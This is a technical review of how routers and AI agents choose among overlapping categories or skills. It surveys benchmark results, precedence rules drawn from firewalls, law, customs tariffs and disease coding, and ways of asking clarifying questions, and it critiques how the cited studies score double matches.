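The score averages three figures. Arch-Router chose the right category for 96.05% of individual messages. It got every message right in 94.98% of spans, which are runs of consecutive messages with the same correct category, and in 88.48% of whole conversations. The closest competitor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 92.79% overall and was slightly better on individual messages, at 96.24%. The requests came from four public collections, including CLINC-150. A language model wrote the category descriptions, which were then checked for consistency with the training data. The paper mentions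 no check for overlap.

The 96% figure limits how much harmful overlap the tests could have contained. By the earlier formula, if a share v of the messages fell in an overlap and half of them belonged in each category, expected accuracy couldn't exceed 1 − v/2. At 96.05% accuracy, v is therefore at most about 8%, and it is that high only if overlap caused every error. A policy author whose list has more overlap than this can expect a lower score.

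Tran and colleagues also found that, in a collection of task-oriented conversations, Arch-Router's first mistake in a span came most often at the first message and steadily less often at later ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came most often at the third message. They conclude that Arch-Router is vulnerable to ambiguous opening requests but follows a conversation well once it has correctly identified what the user wants.

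Almost any router would show part of this pattern. Every span has a first message, but the average span in this collection has only about 2.6 messages, so a router has fewer chances to fail later. The comparison with Claude is more informative because both models handled the same conversations. But the analysis doesn't show whether an opening request failed because it was vague or because two descriptions fit it.

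### A second weather category

Larson and Leach measured the effect of overlap directly in 2022, although with trained classifiers rather than routers that read descriptions. They trained a classifier on the 150 categories of CLINC-150, one of which is "weather". It classified every weather request in the test correctly. They then added a 151st category, "get_weather", from another collection and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the same weather requests fell to 60%.

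Most of the other 40% presumably went to "get_weather", which is just as good a label for a question about the temperature in Tampa. Larson and Leach warn that this could cause trouble, especially if the two categories trigger different software.

They then combined 13 collections, after reviewing the categories for what they call collisions. Two categories collide if enough requests in one overlap in meaning with enough requests in the other. Some pairs of categories collide only with each other. Other categories form groups in which every category collides with every other, such as three weather categories from three collections. Hierarchical collisions involve a broad category, such as the general banking category mentioned earlier.

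The researchers built one dataset, Redwood, in which they merged or removed overlapping categories, and another in which they kept them. A classifier reached 91.3% accuracy on Redwood and 86.1% on the other dataset. The second dataset also had more categories, 619 instead of 451, which could have made it harder. But its categories that didn't overlap with others still averaged 91%, so the overlap is more likely the cause of the lower accuracy.

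| Collisions per category | Number of categories | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 322 | 91% |
| 1 | 74 | 80% |
| 2 | 42 | 81% |
| 3 | 51 | 79% |
| 4 | 15 | 81% |
| 5 | 11 | 80% |
| 6 | 13 | 89% |
| 14 | 8 | 57% |

Categories with one collision scored about 11 points lower than those with none, but scores were no lower for categories with up to five collisions. These scores are surprisingly high. If colliding categories were exact duplicates with the same number of examples, a classifier could only guess between them, and would score 50% with one collision and 25% with three. Categories with 14 collisions still scored 57%, while guessing among 15 duplicates would score about 7%.

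Many of the categories probably overlap only in part, so some of their requests have one clear answer. Larson and Leach suggest that the classifier can also learn the nuances of each category, which might explain the high score for categories with six collisions. But those nuances may be habits of the people who wrote each collection. For example, two of the sample music requests from one collection name a decade, as in "play magic sam from the thirties", while the samples from the other collections don't. A classifier could use these mentions to tell two music categories apart. That would raise its accuracy, but the routing would be arbitrary, because no policy author would want a decade to determine where a song request goes.

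The paper also tests two ways to find collisions automatically, both of which need example requests. One trains a classifier on the existing categories and runs it on the requests for a new category. If most of them land in a single existing category, the two probably collide. The other calculates how well the requests in category A cover those in category B:

Coverage(A, B) = (1/|B|) Σ max sim(a, b)

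For each request in B, the program finds the most similar request in A, then averages these similarities to get the coverage. If B has two requests whose best matches score 0.9 and 0.7, the coverage is 0.8.

Larson and Leach compare the methods by AUC, the probability that a method rates a random colliding pair as more suspicious than a random non-colliding pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Coverage reached 0.963 with the best embedding model and 0.931 when it compared words and short phrases instead. The classifier method reached 0.756, but on a different set of comparisons.

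### Scoring a request with two right answers

In the weather experiment, many of the "errors" were correct answers under the other label, but a test that allows one label per request counts them as mistakes. Merging "weather" with "get_weather" would therefore raise the score even if the classifier handled every request as before. Some of Redwood's advantage over the unmerged dataset must come from this change in counting. Larson and Leach don't report how the unmerged classifier would score if colliding labels counted as one.

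A test could instead accept either label when a request matches two categories. In the earlier example with 1,000 requests, this would raise the score of the router that flips a coin from 90% to 100%. The higher score is misleading if the author cares which category each request reaches, because the router sends about half of the double matches to the wrong category. If the author doesn't care, the router has made no mistakes, and the 90% score is misleading.

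Single-label accuracy is therefore meaningful inside an overlap only if the labels show where the author wants each request to go. In the unmerged dataset, they show only which collection a request came from. A better test would count an error when a request reaches a destination the author would have rejected. This requires asking the author about requests that match two descriptions, and the author may never have decided where those should go.

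### Competing skills with similar descriptions

Language models that read descriptions also make more errors when a list contains similar options. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, on made-up lists of skills. With 20 distinct skills, neither model made any errors. When each skill had one competitor with a similar description, accuracy fell by 7% to 30%, and with two competitors it fell by 17% to 63%. Replacing the 20 distinct skills with ten pairs of similar ones also lowered accuracy, by 18% to 30%, so the length of the list alone doesn't explain the errors.

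Li writes that each competitor in this experiment performs a different operation, such as computing an average when the request is for a sum, so only one skill is correct. But the paper's appendix gives "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers" as examples from the same experiment, and any of these would add up the numbers. If many of the competitors were like that, the experiment tested equivalent categories rather than confusable wording, and many of the answers counted as errors were right.

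One result fits this second reading. With ten skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o-mini scored 37%, close to the 33% that a model would score if it always found the right group of three and then picked at random. GPT-4o scored 70% on the same lists, so it had some way of finding the expected skill.

The same problem may affect Li's best-known finding, that accuracy collapses as a list grows. Both models scored above 90% with up to 20 skills but only about 20% with 200. Li compares this to the limits of human working memory. However, the 200 skills consisted of 40 kinds with five versions of each. Suppose the versions are interchangeable, and a model always finds the right kind but picks at random among the versions listed. If each of the other four versions is on the list with probability p, the expected accuracy is

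(1 − (1 − p)⁵) / 5p

This gives 61% for a random list of 50 skills, 39% for 100 and 20% for all 200. Li's fitted curves give roughly 70%, 43% and 20%. The paper shows too few of the skills to confirm that the versions were interchangeable, but duplicates could account for most of the drop without any limit on the models' capacity.

Li also tried hierarchical routing, in which the model first chooses a group of similar skills and then a skill within it. On lists of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to between 83% and 85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. The first step is easy because the groups are distinct. The high accuracy on the second step is harder to explain, because each group consisted of three near-synonyms and random picks would be right only a third of the time. In the paper's sample prompt for this step, the expected skill is listed first.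 If the other prompts had the same order, a model that favored the first option would have looked accurate.

### Agents that load no skill

Later studies tested newer models on real skills and let the agent decide whether to load one. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave three models 82 tasks from a public benchmark, along with the skills each task needed. They then added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills from an online marketplace. Recall, the share of needed skills that the agent loaded, fell from 73.6% to 27.4%. The share of runs in which the agent loaded nothing rose from 9.3% to 51.6%.

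Wrong picks were much less common. The paper counts them on a slightly larger set of 86 tasks:

| Irrelevant skills added | Recall | Loaded nothing | Loaded an irrelevant skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 9.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 67.8% | 13.0% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 1.83% |
| 1,000 | 27.6% | 50.8% | 7.19% |

The models could usually recognize the right skills when that was all they had to do. When Liu, Chen and Zhang asked them only to select skills from the same list, which included 1,000 irrelevant ones, recall was 73.9%. GLM-5's recall was 82.5% when it only selected skills and 20.9% when it also had to do the task. A router like Arch-Router, which only selects, should therefore suffer less from this problem than an agent that is also reading files and planning its work.

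Most of the drop in recall came from the text of the irrelevant skills rather than the length they added to the prompt. In a test on ten of the tasks, the researchers replaced the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and file locations with placeholders of about the same length. Recall rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, compared with 73.5% when there were no extra skills. Hiding only the descriptions raised recall to 63.3%, although the researchers ran that version only once per task and model. Descriptions of irrelevant skills can therefore make an agent less likely to load the right skill, even when it doesn't choose the irrelevant ones.

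Failures like these are easy to miss for anyone who checks only the finished work, because an agent may complete the task without the skill. On a smaller set of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's recall dropped from 81.3% to 30.9% with 1,000 irrelevant skills. But the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%.

In *SKILL-USE* (August 2026), Han, Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with much shorter lists. They gave agents the one skill a task needed and up to 29 others, chosen at random. Most of the decline came as the list grew from one skill to ten, with little change from ten to 30. In most failures, the agent used no skill. Agents picked a wrong skill in at most a few percent of runs, mainly when that skill, such as "software-architecture", had a broad description that overlapped with others. Agents that had often ignored the needed skill used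 it more when the researchers put its full text in the prompt.

Models also make the opposite error of using a skill when a task doesn't need it. Han and colleagues tested this with 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but didn't require it. Models that were better at using skills when they applied also tended to use them unnecessarily more often. Many of the unnecessary uses came from requests to write a document about the skill's subject.

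### Similar skills and unrelated ones

Wrong picks may be rare in these two studies because most of the added skills had nothing to do with the task. For each task, *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, July 2026) deliberately included three skills that looked relevant but didn't apply, along with two unrelated ones. It measures selection with F1, which is twice the number of needed skills the agent selected, divided by the number it selected plus the number it needed. An agent that needs one skill scores 1 if it selects only that skill, and 0.67 if it also selects a wrong one.

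With these five extra skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection score fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, fell from 0.92 to 0.44. GPT-5.5 dropped only from 1.00 to 0.96. Because F1 penalizes both missing and unnecessary skills, these figures don't show how often an agent chose a wrong skill instead of the right one.

In another test, Zhu and colleagues kept the number of extra skills at 50 and varied only how similar they were to the needed ones. The models only had to select skills, as a router does.

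| Model | F1 with unrelated skills | F1 with very similar skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Similar descriptions clearly make selection harder, even for recent models. This is mostly evidence about confusable skills, since the researchers count the similar ones as inapplicable. In their largest test, they added 50,000 skills from public collections, and GPT-5.5's score fell to 0.33. But some of the added skills could probably do the job, so part of the drop may again come from correct answers marked wrong.

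### Overlap and arbitrary picks

The share of requests misrouted because of overlap is the share that fit two categories multiplied by how often the router picks the wrong one for those requests. Studies that add random skills produce few such requests. Liu, Chen and Zhang also excluded any skill with the same name as one the task needed, which removed the most obvious duplicates. Their low rate of wrong picks therefore doesn't show that a router chooses well when a request fits two categories.

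The few remaining near-duplicates suggest that the second number can be high. With 1,000 skills added, more than half of the runs in which an agent loaded an irrelevant skill involved a close match for a needed skill that the agent had missed. One financial task needed a skill called "pdf", and the library also contained "pdf-reader". Kimi K2.5 loaded "pdf-reader" instead in all three of its runs, MiniMax M2.5 in two of three, and GLM-5 in none. Substitutions therefore occurred in five of nine runs, compared with 3.79% of all runs with a library of that size. This task is an extreme case, and "pdf-reader" may have worked just as well, but it shows that substitutions can be frequent where two skills overlap even when the average is low.

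Those picks may not have been arbitrary. Kimi K2.5 chose consistently, and "pdf-reader" is a sensible choice for reading a PDF. The researchers didn't rerun the task with the two skills in a different order or with their descriptions reworded, so we can't tell whether something irrelevant decided the choice. The earlier experiments with equivalent tools included such changes, so they are better evidence that overlap leads to arbitrary picks. The skill studies show that a more common problem for an agent with a large and varied library is failing to pick any skill.

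An agent can ignore its skills and still do the task, but Arch-Router has to return either a category or "other". Tran and colleagues' warning is about that forced choice, which none of these studies tested. If a router returned "other" because two categories fit well, the request would go to the default model, and whoever wrote the category descriptions might never learn that both had fit.

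## Rules and questions that settle a double match

Policy authors can't remove every overlap, but they can write a precedence rule that decides in advance which category wins when two match. Firewalls, courts, customs offices and hospitals all use such rules, but each rule depends on something that a list of plain-language categories may lack. The alternative is to ask someone. The test case is again "Check the non-compete clause in this NDA", which fits both "review contract clauses" and "analyze legal documents".

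### First match and longest prefix

Firewalls use first match, which can settle any overlap because it only requires an order. The non-compete request goes to the contract model if the contract category comes before "analyze legal documents", which otherwise shadows it. This shadowing happens easily when an author adds each new category at the bottom, since new categories are often exceptions to old ones.

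A first-match rule also requires a yes-or-no answer on whether each category fits. The vLLM Semantic Router gets these answers by comparing scores with thresholds before it applies priority. Arch-Router instead prompts the model to choose the best match from the whole list, so even a carefully chosen category order may not have the intended effect.

When an address matches two rules, an internet router follows the more specific one, as Wahdwa, Pal and colleagues (2015) explain in *Rules in Play*. An address in the older IPv4 format is a string of 32 bits, and each rule in a routing table covers all the addresses that start with certain bits, called a prefix. A prefix of n bits covers 2³²⁻ⁿ addresses, so a 16-bit prefix covers 65,536 and a 24-bit prefix covers 256. If an address matches both, the router follows the rule with the longer prefix.

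Prefixes can't partly overlap. If two of them match the same address, both are beginnings of that address, so the shorter one is also the beginning of the longer one, and its rule contains the other. A computer can tell which is more specific by counting bits. Wahdwa and colleagues point out that sorting the rules by prefix length turns the procedure into first match. Longest prefix is therefore a way to work out the order of the rules automatically.

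This stops working when rules depend on two things at once. *Logical Peering for Interdomain Networking on Testbeds*, by Yao, Cao and colleagues (2020), describes a system whose policies apply to pairs of prefixes, one for the traffic's source and one for its destination. Suppose one policy covers everything from network A, and another covers everything to network B. Traffic from A to B matches both, but each policy also covers traffic that the other doesn't. Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing policies of the same type to overlap only if they are equal or one contains the other. They also mention a convention that considers the source first for outgoing traffic and the destination first for incoming traffic.

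"Translate documents" and "legal questions" overlap in the same way, except that one names an operation and the other a subject, instead of a source and a destination. An author could copy the convention by ranking operations above subjects, which would send "translate this lease" to the translation category. That wouldn't help with the non-compete request, because both of its categories name an operation.

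Specificity settles the non-compete request because one category contains the other. But no one can compute this from the wording as they could from a prefix. Word count is unreliable because a longer description can cover more, as "analyze legal documents, including contracts, judgments, statutes and wills" does compared with "review contract clauses." An author could count the requests each category receives and treat the smaller category as more specific, but a category can receive fewer requests without being a special case of the other. A person or a language model has to judge whether one description contains the other, and either can get it wrong.

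### The more specific law

Lawyers have a similar maxim, *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, which means the more specific law overrides the more general one. For example, a statute on apartment leases would override a statute on contracts where the two conflict. Under this maxim, the non-compete request belongs in "review contract clauses".

*Lex specialis* gives the wrong result for the law firm in the earlier example. The firm's compliance officer added the category "analyze legal documents" to keep clients' papers on the firm's own computers, but the maxim would select the old contract category and send the NDA to an outside model.

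Two other maxims could prevent this. A later law overrides an earlier one, and a law from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority. Both would favor the officer's category if the officer outranks whoever wrote the old one. But a router that receives only names and descriptions can't apply these maxims, because it lacks the date of each category and the rank of its author. The maxims can also conflict. Traditionally, a later general law doesn't override an earlier specific one unless the legislature meant it to, so the answer again depends on what the author wanted.

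### Rule 3 of the customs tariff

Customs officers have to classify every product that crosses a border, so their rules don't stop at specificity. The World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains the Harmonized System, which sorts goods into about 1,200 headings with four-digit codes and then into six-digit subheadings. When a product seems to fit more than one heading, officers apply the WCO's *Rule 3*, which has three steps:

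1. Choose the heading with the most specific description.
2. If that fails for a mixture, a composite product or a retail set, classify it by the part that gives the whole its essential character.
3. If that fails too, choose the heading that comes last in numerical order.

The non-compete request would go to "review contract clauses" at step 1. According to the WCO's notes, there is no hard and fast test of specificity, but as a guide, a name is more specific than a class. An electric shaver therefore belongs under the heading that names shavers, not under electric hand tools.

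Customs rules classify tufted carpets made for cars as carpets, not car accessories. Neither heading contains the other, since most carpets aren't for cars and most car accessories aren't carpets. Customs officers therefore use a looser test of specificity and choose the heading that identifies the goods more clearly. Unlike longest prefix, this test can rank categories that only partly overlap, but it requires judgment. By analogy, "translate this lease" belongs in "translate documents", because that description identifies what the requester wants more clearly than "legal questions" does.

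Step 2 suits requests with several parts, such as "Translate this lease and tell me whether I can end it early". Each of the two categories describes only part of this request, and Rule 3 treats such headings as equally specific, even if one is more detailed. The WCO's example is a boxed spaghetti meal with pasta, grated cheese and tomato sauce, which officers classify as pasta. The lease request is arguably mainly a legal question, with the translation as a means of answering it. But the WCO lists bulk, quantity, weight, value and role as possible signs of essential character without ranking them, so someone else could reasonably decide it is mainly a translation.

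Step 3 always gives an answer, but it is the opposite of the firewall rule. On an alphabetical list, "analyze legal documents" comes before "review contract clauses", so first match would choose the general category and the customs tie-break would choose the contract one. A public tie-break is useful because it makes it easier for every customs office to reach the same answer, even though a heading's number is not a good reason in itself. A policy author could deliberately adopt either convention for the same reason without making the resulting decisions arbitrary.

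### Exclusion notes and hit policies

Rule 3 applies only if the tariff's section and chapter notes don't already determine the heading. Some of these notes exclude particular goods from a chapter and name the heading where those goods belong.

Doctors' offices and hospitals use similar notes in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The American version has two kinds. An "Excludes1" note generally means that a coder shouldn't use the two codes together. For example, the entry for type 2 diabetes excludes gestational diabetes, which has its own code. An "Excludes2" note means that the other condition isn't part of this code, but a patient can have both. The entry for the common cold has this kind of note for allergic rhinitis (hay fever), so a patient with both conditions can get both codes.

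An author could add a note to "analyze legal documents" that excludes contract clauses and points to "review contract clauses". The non-compete request would then fit only one description, regardless of the order of the categories. Notes can also settle partial overlaps. But an author has to foresee each overlap, and a list of ten categories has 45 pairs to check. Exclusions can also create gaps. If each legal category excludes what the other covers, the non-compete request fits neither. If someone later deletes the contract category but leaves the note in place, contract requests no longer fit either description.

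A decision table handles all double matches with one setting, called the hit policy in the Decision Model and Notation (DMN) standard. In a table used for routing, each category could be a row, with its model as the output.

| Hit policy | If two rows match | The non-compete request |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | The table is invalid | The author has to change the categories |
| Any | Both rows must give the same output | Works only if both categories lead to one model |
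| Priority | The output that ranks higher wins | Goes to whichever model the author ranked higher |
| First | The row that comes first wins | Goes to whichever category comes first |
| Collect | The table returns every matching output | Goes to both models |

Unlike First, which ranks rows, Priority ranks outputs. This would help the law firm because the compliance officer could rank the model on the firm's own computers above every outside model. Any request that matched a category leading to that model would then stay on those computers, however specific the other category was. This works only if the same ranking of models is right for every double match. A ranking by confidentiality, for instance, could send a difficult contract to a secure but mediocre model.

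Unique is the safest policy for a formal table, but no program can verify that a list of plain-language categories meets it.

### Language models that apply the customs rules

The customs rules are a good test of whether language models can follow precedence rules, because they are public and experts apply them every day. Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *HSCODECOMP*, from 632 products sold online. The task is to find each product's ten-digit American code, which adds four national digits to the international six. The best of the 23 models and agents tested, a GPT-5 agent with search tools and product photos, got 46.8% of the codes right, compared with 95.0% for human experts. It got the first four digits right for 72.1% of products and the first six for 62.4%.

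The researchers also gave some agents expert-written guidelines for products that seem to fit several headings. The best agent's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 43.8%, and a weaker agent's barely changed. An earlier version of the paper, *HSCodeComp* by Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), includes a third agent that improved from 41.3% to 43.0%, a result missing from the later version's table. Lan and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to combine abstract rules with messy product descriptions, but a three-point change amounts to 19 products, and the 95% confidence interval for the best agent's score is almost eight points wide. It is safer to conclude that the guidelines brought no clear benefit. Removing access to the tariff itself had a larger effect, lowering the best agent's accuracy by ten points.

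These models date from 2025. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer one, Qwen3.6-plus, on the same products in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*. They led the model through fixed steps instead of letting it plan its own work. The system retrieves about 40 headings, and the model cuts them to ten by reading the headings alone. It then receives the section and chapter notes, which can rule out a heading that otherwise looks right. It narrows the list to three headings, finds the subheading and quotes the notes that support its answer.

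The system matched the benchmark's labels for 75.0% of products at four digits and 64.2% at six, only slightly more than the best agent in the earlier tests. In 102 of the 158 errors at four digits, the model kept the labeled heading on its shortlist but ranked another first. Only 35 errors occurred because the system failed to retrieve the labeled heading. Most of the errors were therefore about precedence, or at least about choosing between plausible candidates.

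Some of the apparent errors may not have been mistakes. The researchers audited all 226 products whose six-digit codes differed from the labels. Another language model first judged each case from the text of the rules, and a customs expert then confirmed or overruled its judgment.

| Verdict | Products |
|---|---|
| The rules support the system's answer better | 96 |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 |
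| The rules support the label better | 34 |
| The product description or label is faulty | 13 |

One of the 83 boundary cases involved the control board of a washing machine. It could count as a control panel or as a washing machine part, and officials have classified such boards both ways. Even with Rule 3 and hundreds of notes, experts don't always agree on which heading takes precedence.

The 96 products in the first row are harder to interpret. If the audit is right, about 15% of the benchmark's labels are wrong. But when Lan and colleagues had a senior expert relabel a tenth of the products, only 2% of the labels differed. The audit's expert saw a model's verdict before deciding, which may have swayed some decisions, and no one audited the 406 products where the system and the label agreed. Zhang and colleagues also miscalculated the corrected accuracy. They put it at about 85.8% if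 the system gets credit for the first and last rows, but their counts give 515 out of 632, or 81.5%.

Training on past decisions doesn't solve the problem either. *ATLAS* (2025) describes a model trained on American customs rulings that got 57.5% of six-digit codes right on rulings it hadn't seen. Customs officials issue rulings mainly on products whose classification someone has questioned, so this test probably contains more double matches than ordinary shipments do.

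The newest models may do better. In *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to sort items into export-control categories and called the results promising. But it tried only a handful of questions and reported no accuracy figure.

### Asking the policy author

A precedence rule can be hard to write in the abstract. Someone who can't say whether "specific beats general" should always hold may still know immediately where a particular NDA should go. Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to computer networks in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*.

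They first measured how common overlaps are in real networks. Access lists and route maps are both ordered sets of rules in which the first matching rule applies. An access list permits or blocks traffic, and a route map determines how to handle the routes that other networks announce.

| Network | Type of list | Lists examined | Share with overlapping rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Access lists | 237 | 29% |
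| Cloud provider | Route maps | 800 | 17.5% |
| University campus | Access lists | 11,088 | 37.7% |
| University campus | Route maps | 169 | 1.2% |

The campus figure for access lists counts only overlaps between rules with different actions. Excluding pairs in which one rule contains the other lowers the share of lists with conflicts from 37.7% to 18.6%. Preferring the more specific rule would therefore settle every conflict in about half of the affected lists, but the other half contain partial overlaps in which neither rule is more specific. No one has published a similar count for plain-language routers, whose lists are usually much shorter.

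Mondal and colleagues then built Clarify, a system for adding a rule to such a list. The network operator describes the new rule in plain English, and GPT-4 writes it in the network's configuration language without seeing the rest of the list. The operator confirms a formal summary of the rule, and software checks the rule against that summary. The rule must still be placed in the list, but the operator's request doesn't determine where.

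The system compares two possible positions for the new rule and searches for an input that the resulting lists would treat differently. In the paper's example, the operator wants to permit certain routes and set a value on them, but an existing rule blocks routes that have passed through a particular network. The system finds a route that meets both conditions and shows the operator the two possible outcomes, accepting the route or rejecting it. The operator chooses one without having to think about the order of the rules.

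If the new rule overlaps with k existing rules, there are k + 1 meaningfully different places to put it. Each answer can rule out about half of these places, so the operator needs to answer about log₂(k + 1) questions. Seven overlapping rules require three questions, and 100 require at most seven.

The method assumes that some position for the new category gives the operator everything they want, which isn't always true. Suppose a first-match router has "analyze legal documents" above "urgent requests", and the operator wants to add "review contract clauses" above the legal category but below the urgent one. No position satisfies both conditions, so the operator has to reorder the old categories too.

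Mondal and colleagues call their work a toy demonstration. Their prototype can place a new rule only at the top or bottom of a list, and they tested it on an invented network of three routers, where building 14 route maps took 17 questions. The questions were about what the operator wanted, and GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on the first attempt, so a more accurate model would not have removed the need for them.

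A similar tool for the legal assistant could show its author the non-compete request and ask which of the two models should get it. But a language model would have to invent requests that seem to fit both descriptions, and even if it found none, some could still exist.

### Asking the requester

A router can also ask the sender a question. *Scaling Intent Understanding* (Nandi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service system at Walmart that sorts messages into 14 categories, such as item availability or car service, and asks a question when a message could plausibly belong to more than one.

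Large models can write good questions but cost too much for this volume of traffic, so the researchers trained a small one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They had few real conversations that began ambiguously, so they generated some. A large model rewrote clear messages to make them ambiguous, then one model played the assistant while another played a customer who knew the original message but revealed its details only when asked. Training the small model on the 85% of conversations that scored highest in an automatic evaluation worked better than training it on all of them.

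Walmart compared the new system with its previous classifier on live traffic. The rate of misrouted messages fell by 8%, and the average time to resolve a problem fell by 19%, even though each step took longer. Customers apparently spent less time on questions than they had previously lost to misrouting.

The paper doesn't give the original rate, so the size of the 8% improvement is unclear. If 10% of messages were misrouted before, a relative reduction of 8% would leave 9.2%, while a reduction of eight percentage points would leave only 2%. Walmart also introduced the new model and the questions together. On clear messages, which need no question, the old classifier was right 97.3% of the time and the new model 99.1%, so some of the improvement may have come from the better classifier.

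Nandi and colleagues assume that the customer has one clear purpose but has expressed it badly. If so, the customer is the right person to ask. "I have a problem with my order" might be about a late delivery or a damaged item, and only the customer knows which.

The non-compete request is already clear, but the policy author hasn't decided where such requests should go. Asking the requester "Do you want to review a contract clause or analyze a legal document?" would probably just puzzle them, because they want both or see no difference. Likewise, the phone company from the earlier example shouldn't ask a customer who wants to cancel whether they would prefer the form or the sales team, unless it is willing to let customers decide.

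### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take time and can annoy people, so a router shouldn't ask about every small doubt. Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, L the loss from a wrong guess and c the cost of a question. If the answer always settles the matter, the router should ask when

(1 − p)L > c

Suppose a wrong guess causes a loss of L = 10 and asking a question causes a loss of c = 2, in the same arbitrary units. At 70% confidence, guessing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the router should ask. At 90%, the expected loss is only 1, so it should guess. The two options are equally good when confidence is 1 − c/L, or 80%.

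An answer doesn't always settle which category is right. If the router would be right with probability a after asking, it should ask only when (a − p)L > c. With a at 90% and p at 70%, the expected gain from asking exactly equals c. In Zhang and colleagues' customs results, the system's first choice matched the label for 75.0% of products at the four-digit level, and one of its top three choices did for 91.5%. If an expert always recognized the labeled heading when it was among the three, asking about every product would gain at most 0.165 × 10 = 1.65 per product on average, which is less than c. Asking only about the doubtful products could still be worthwhile.

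Some mistakes are also worse than others. Suppose the law firm's router assigns a 70% probability that a document belongs with the outside model. Sending a confidential document outside has a loss of 10, while keeping an ordinary one inside has a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 3 for the outside model and 0.7 for the inside model. The router should choose the inside model, even though it is probably the wrong category, rather than ask a question that has a loss of 2.

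The hard part is finding p. In the earlier softmax example, the same two similarities gave the general legal category a share of 55% at one temperature and 88% at another. A router that treated these shares as probabilities would ask at the first setting and guess at the second for the same request. An author would need to check the shares against past requests with known answers. Finding p is even harder with Arch-Router, because it returns only a name. Running it several times doesn't solve the problem, since a model that always picks the first category on the list would look completely certain.

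One answer from the policy author can settle many requests. Suppose the author wants all requests like the non-compete one in the same category, and the router gives one category a 70% probability of being the right one. Each guess then has an expected loss of 3. If interrupting the author counts as a loss of 50, asking once is better than guessing when there are at least 17 such requests. This doesn't work if the author wants some of the requests in each category and can't say how to tell them apart.

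### General and multiple destinations

When a router is unsure which of two specialized destinations to choose, it can send the request to both or to a general one. Suppose the general model's answer is always somewhat worse, at a cost of 2.5, and running two models and reading both answers costs an extra 1.5. The expected costs for the earlier example are then as follows.

| Response | At 70% confidence | At 90% confidence |
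|---|---|---|
| Guess | 3 | 1 |
| Ask | 2 | 2 |
| Use a general model | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Use both models | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Of the router's options, only guessing has drawbacks that depend on how confident the router is. Guessing is usually best when confidence is high, but when it is low, the choice depends on the drawbacks of the alternatives.

Double matches shouldn't automatically go to the same general destination as requests that match nothing. On the internet, the default route has a prefix of zero bits, so it matches every address but is used only when no other rule matches. A double match has two suitable destinations, and sending it to the default model would use neither. A broader category that contains both candidates is a better fallback. For the non-compete request, that category is "analyze legal documents", which is already one of the candidates, so falling back to it would mean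 never using the contract model for such requests.

General categories also tend to receive requests that belong elsewhere. The customs tariff has catch-all headings, such as "other articles of plastics". Zhang and colleagues report that a model without the fixed steps will often put a self-adhesive phone screen protector there, even though another heading lists self-adhesive plastic film.

A router can learn to recognize when no category fits. Nandi and colleagues removed the correct category from the list in some of their training examples and taught the model to answer "out of domain" for them. Their model recognized 94% of unrelated requests, compared with 88% for the old classifier, though with only 50 test messages the difference is three messages. Because the model can also ask a question, it has separate responses for a message that fits no category and one that could fit several,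 whereas Arch-Router has only "other".

Sending a request to both destinations works best when they only produce text. Two models could each check the non-compete clause, and the requester might benefit from a second opinion. It is a bad idea when the destinations take actions, since two refund systems could pay the same customer twice. It would also be wrong for the law firm, because one copy of the NDA would still go outside the firm.

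Some messages should go to two destinations because they contain two requests. Under the WCO's notes, customs officers classify a bottle of spirits and a bottle of wine in a gift pack separately, instead of classifying the whole pack by its essential character. Similarly, a message that asks for a lease translation and a restaurant booking should go to two destinations, and Plano-Orchestrator can return several names for it.

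When a request matches two categories that each set conditions on how to handle it, a router may be able to satisfy both with a single destination. Yao and colleagues built a system in which traffic must follow a path that complies with both the sender's policy and the recipient's. If no such path exists, the network drops the traffic. The law firm could likewise look for a model that is good with contracts and runs on the firm's own computers. If it found none, it would have to decide which condition to give up, or leave the NDA to a lawyer.

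## Writing and testing descriptions that keep categories apart

A policy author can prevent many double matches by wording the descriptions differently. The main methods are to describe what is unique to each category, state what it excludes, add borderline examples, divide requests by one criterion at a time, merge categories that share a destination, and add a category for requests that fit nowhere else. The evidence for these methods is uneven. Most of it comes from studies of tools, and several of those studies changed other things at the same time.

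### Drafting methods

Authors often write descriptions one at a time, so each one explains what its category is for but not how it differs from the others. "Review contract clauses" is a fair description, but nothing in it distinguishes it from "analyze legal documents". *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), which studies tools whose behavior a model has to learn by using them, includes a prompt that instructs the model to rewrite descriptions around what distinguishes each tool and to "Compare tools relatively, not absolutely". A human author can do the same by writing the descriptions side by side. Few tool developers seem to do this. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a panel of language models examined 856 tools and judged that 89.3% lacked adequate guidance on when to use them.

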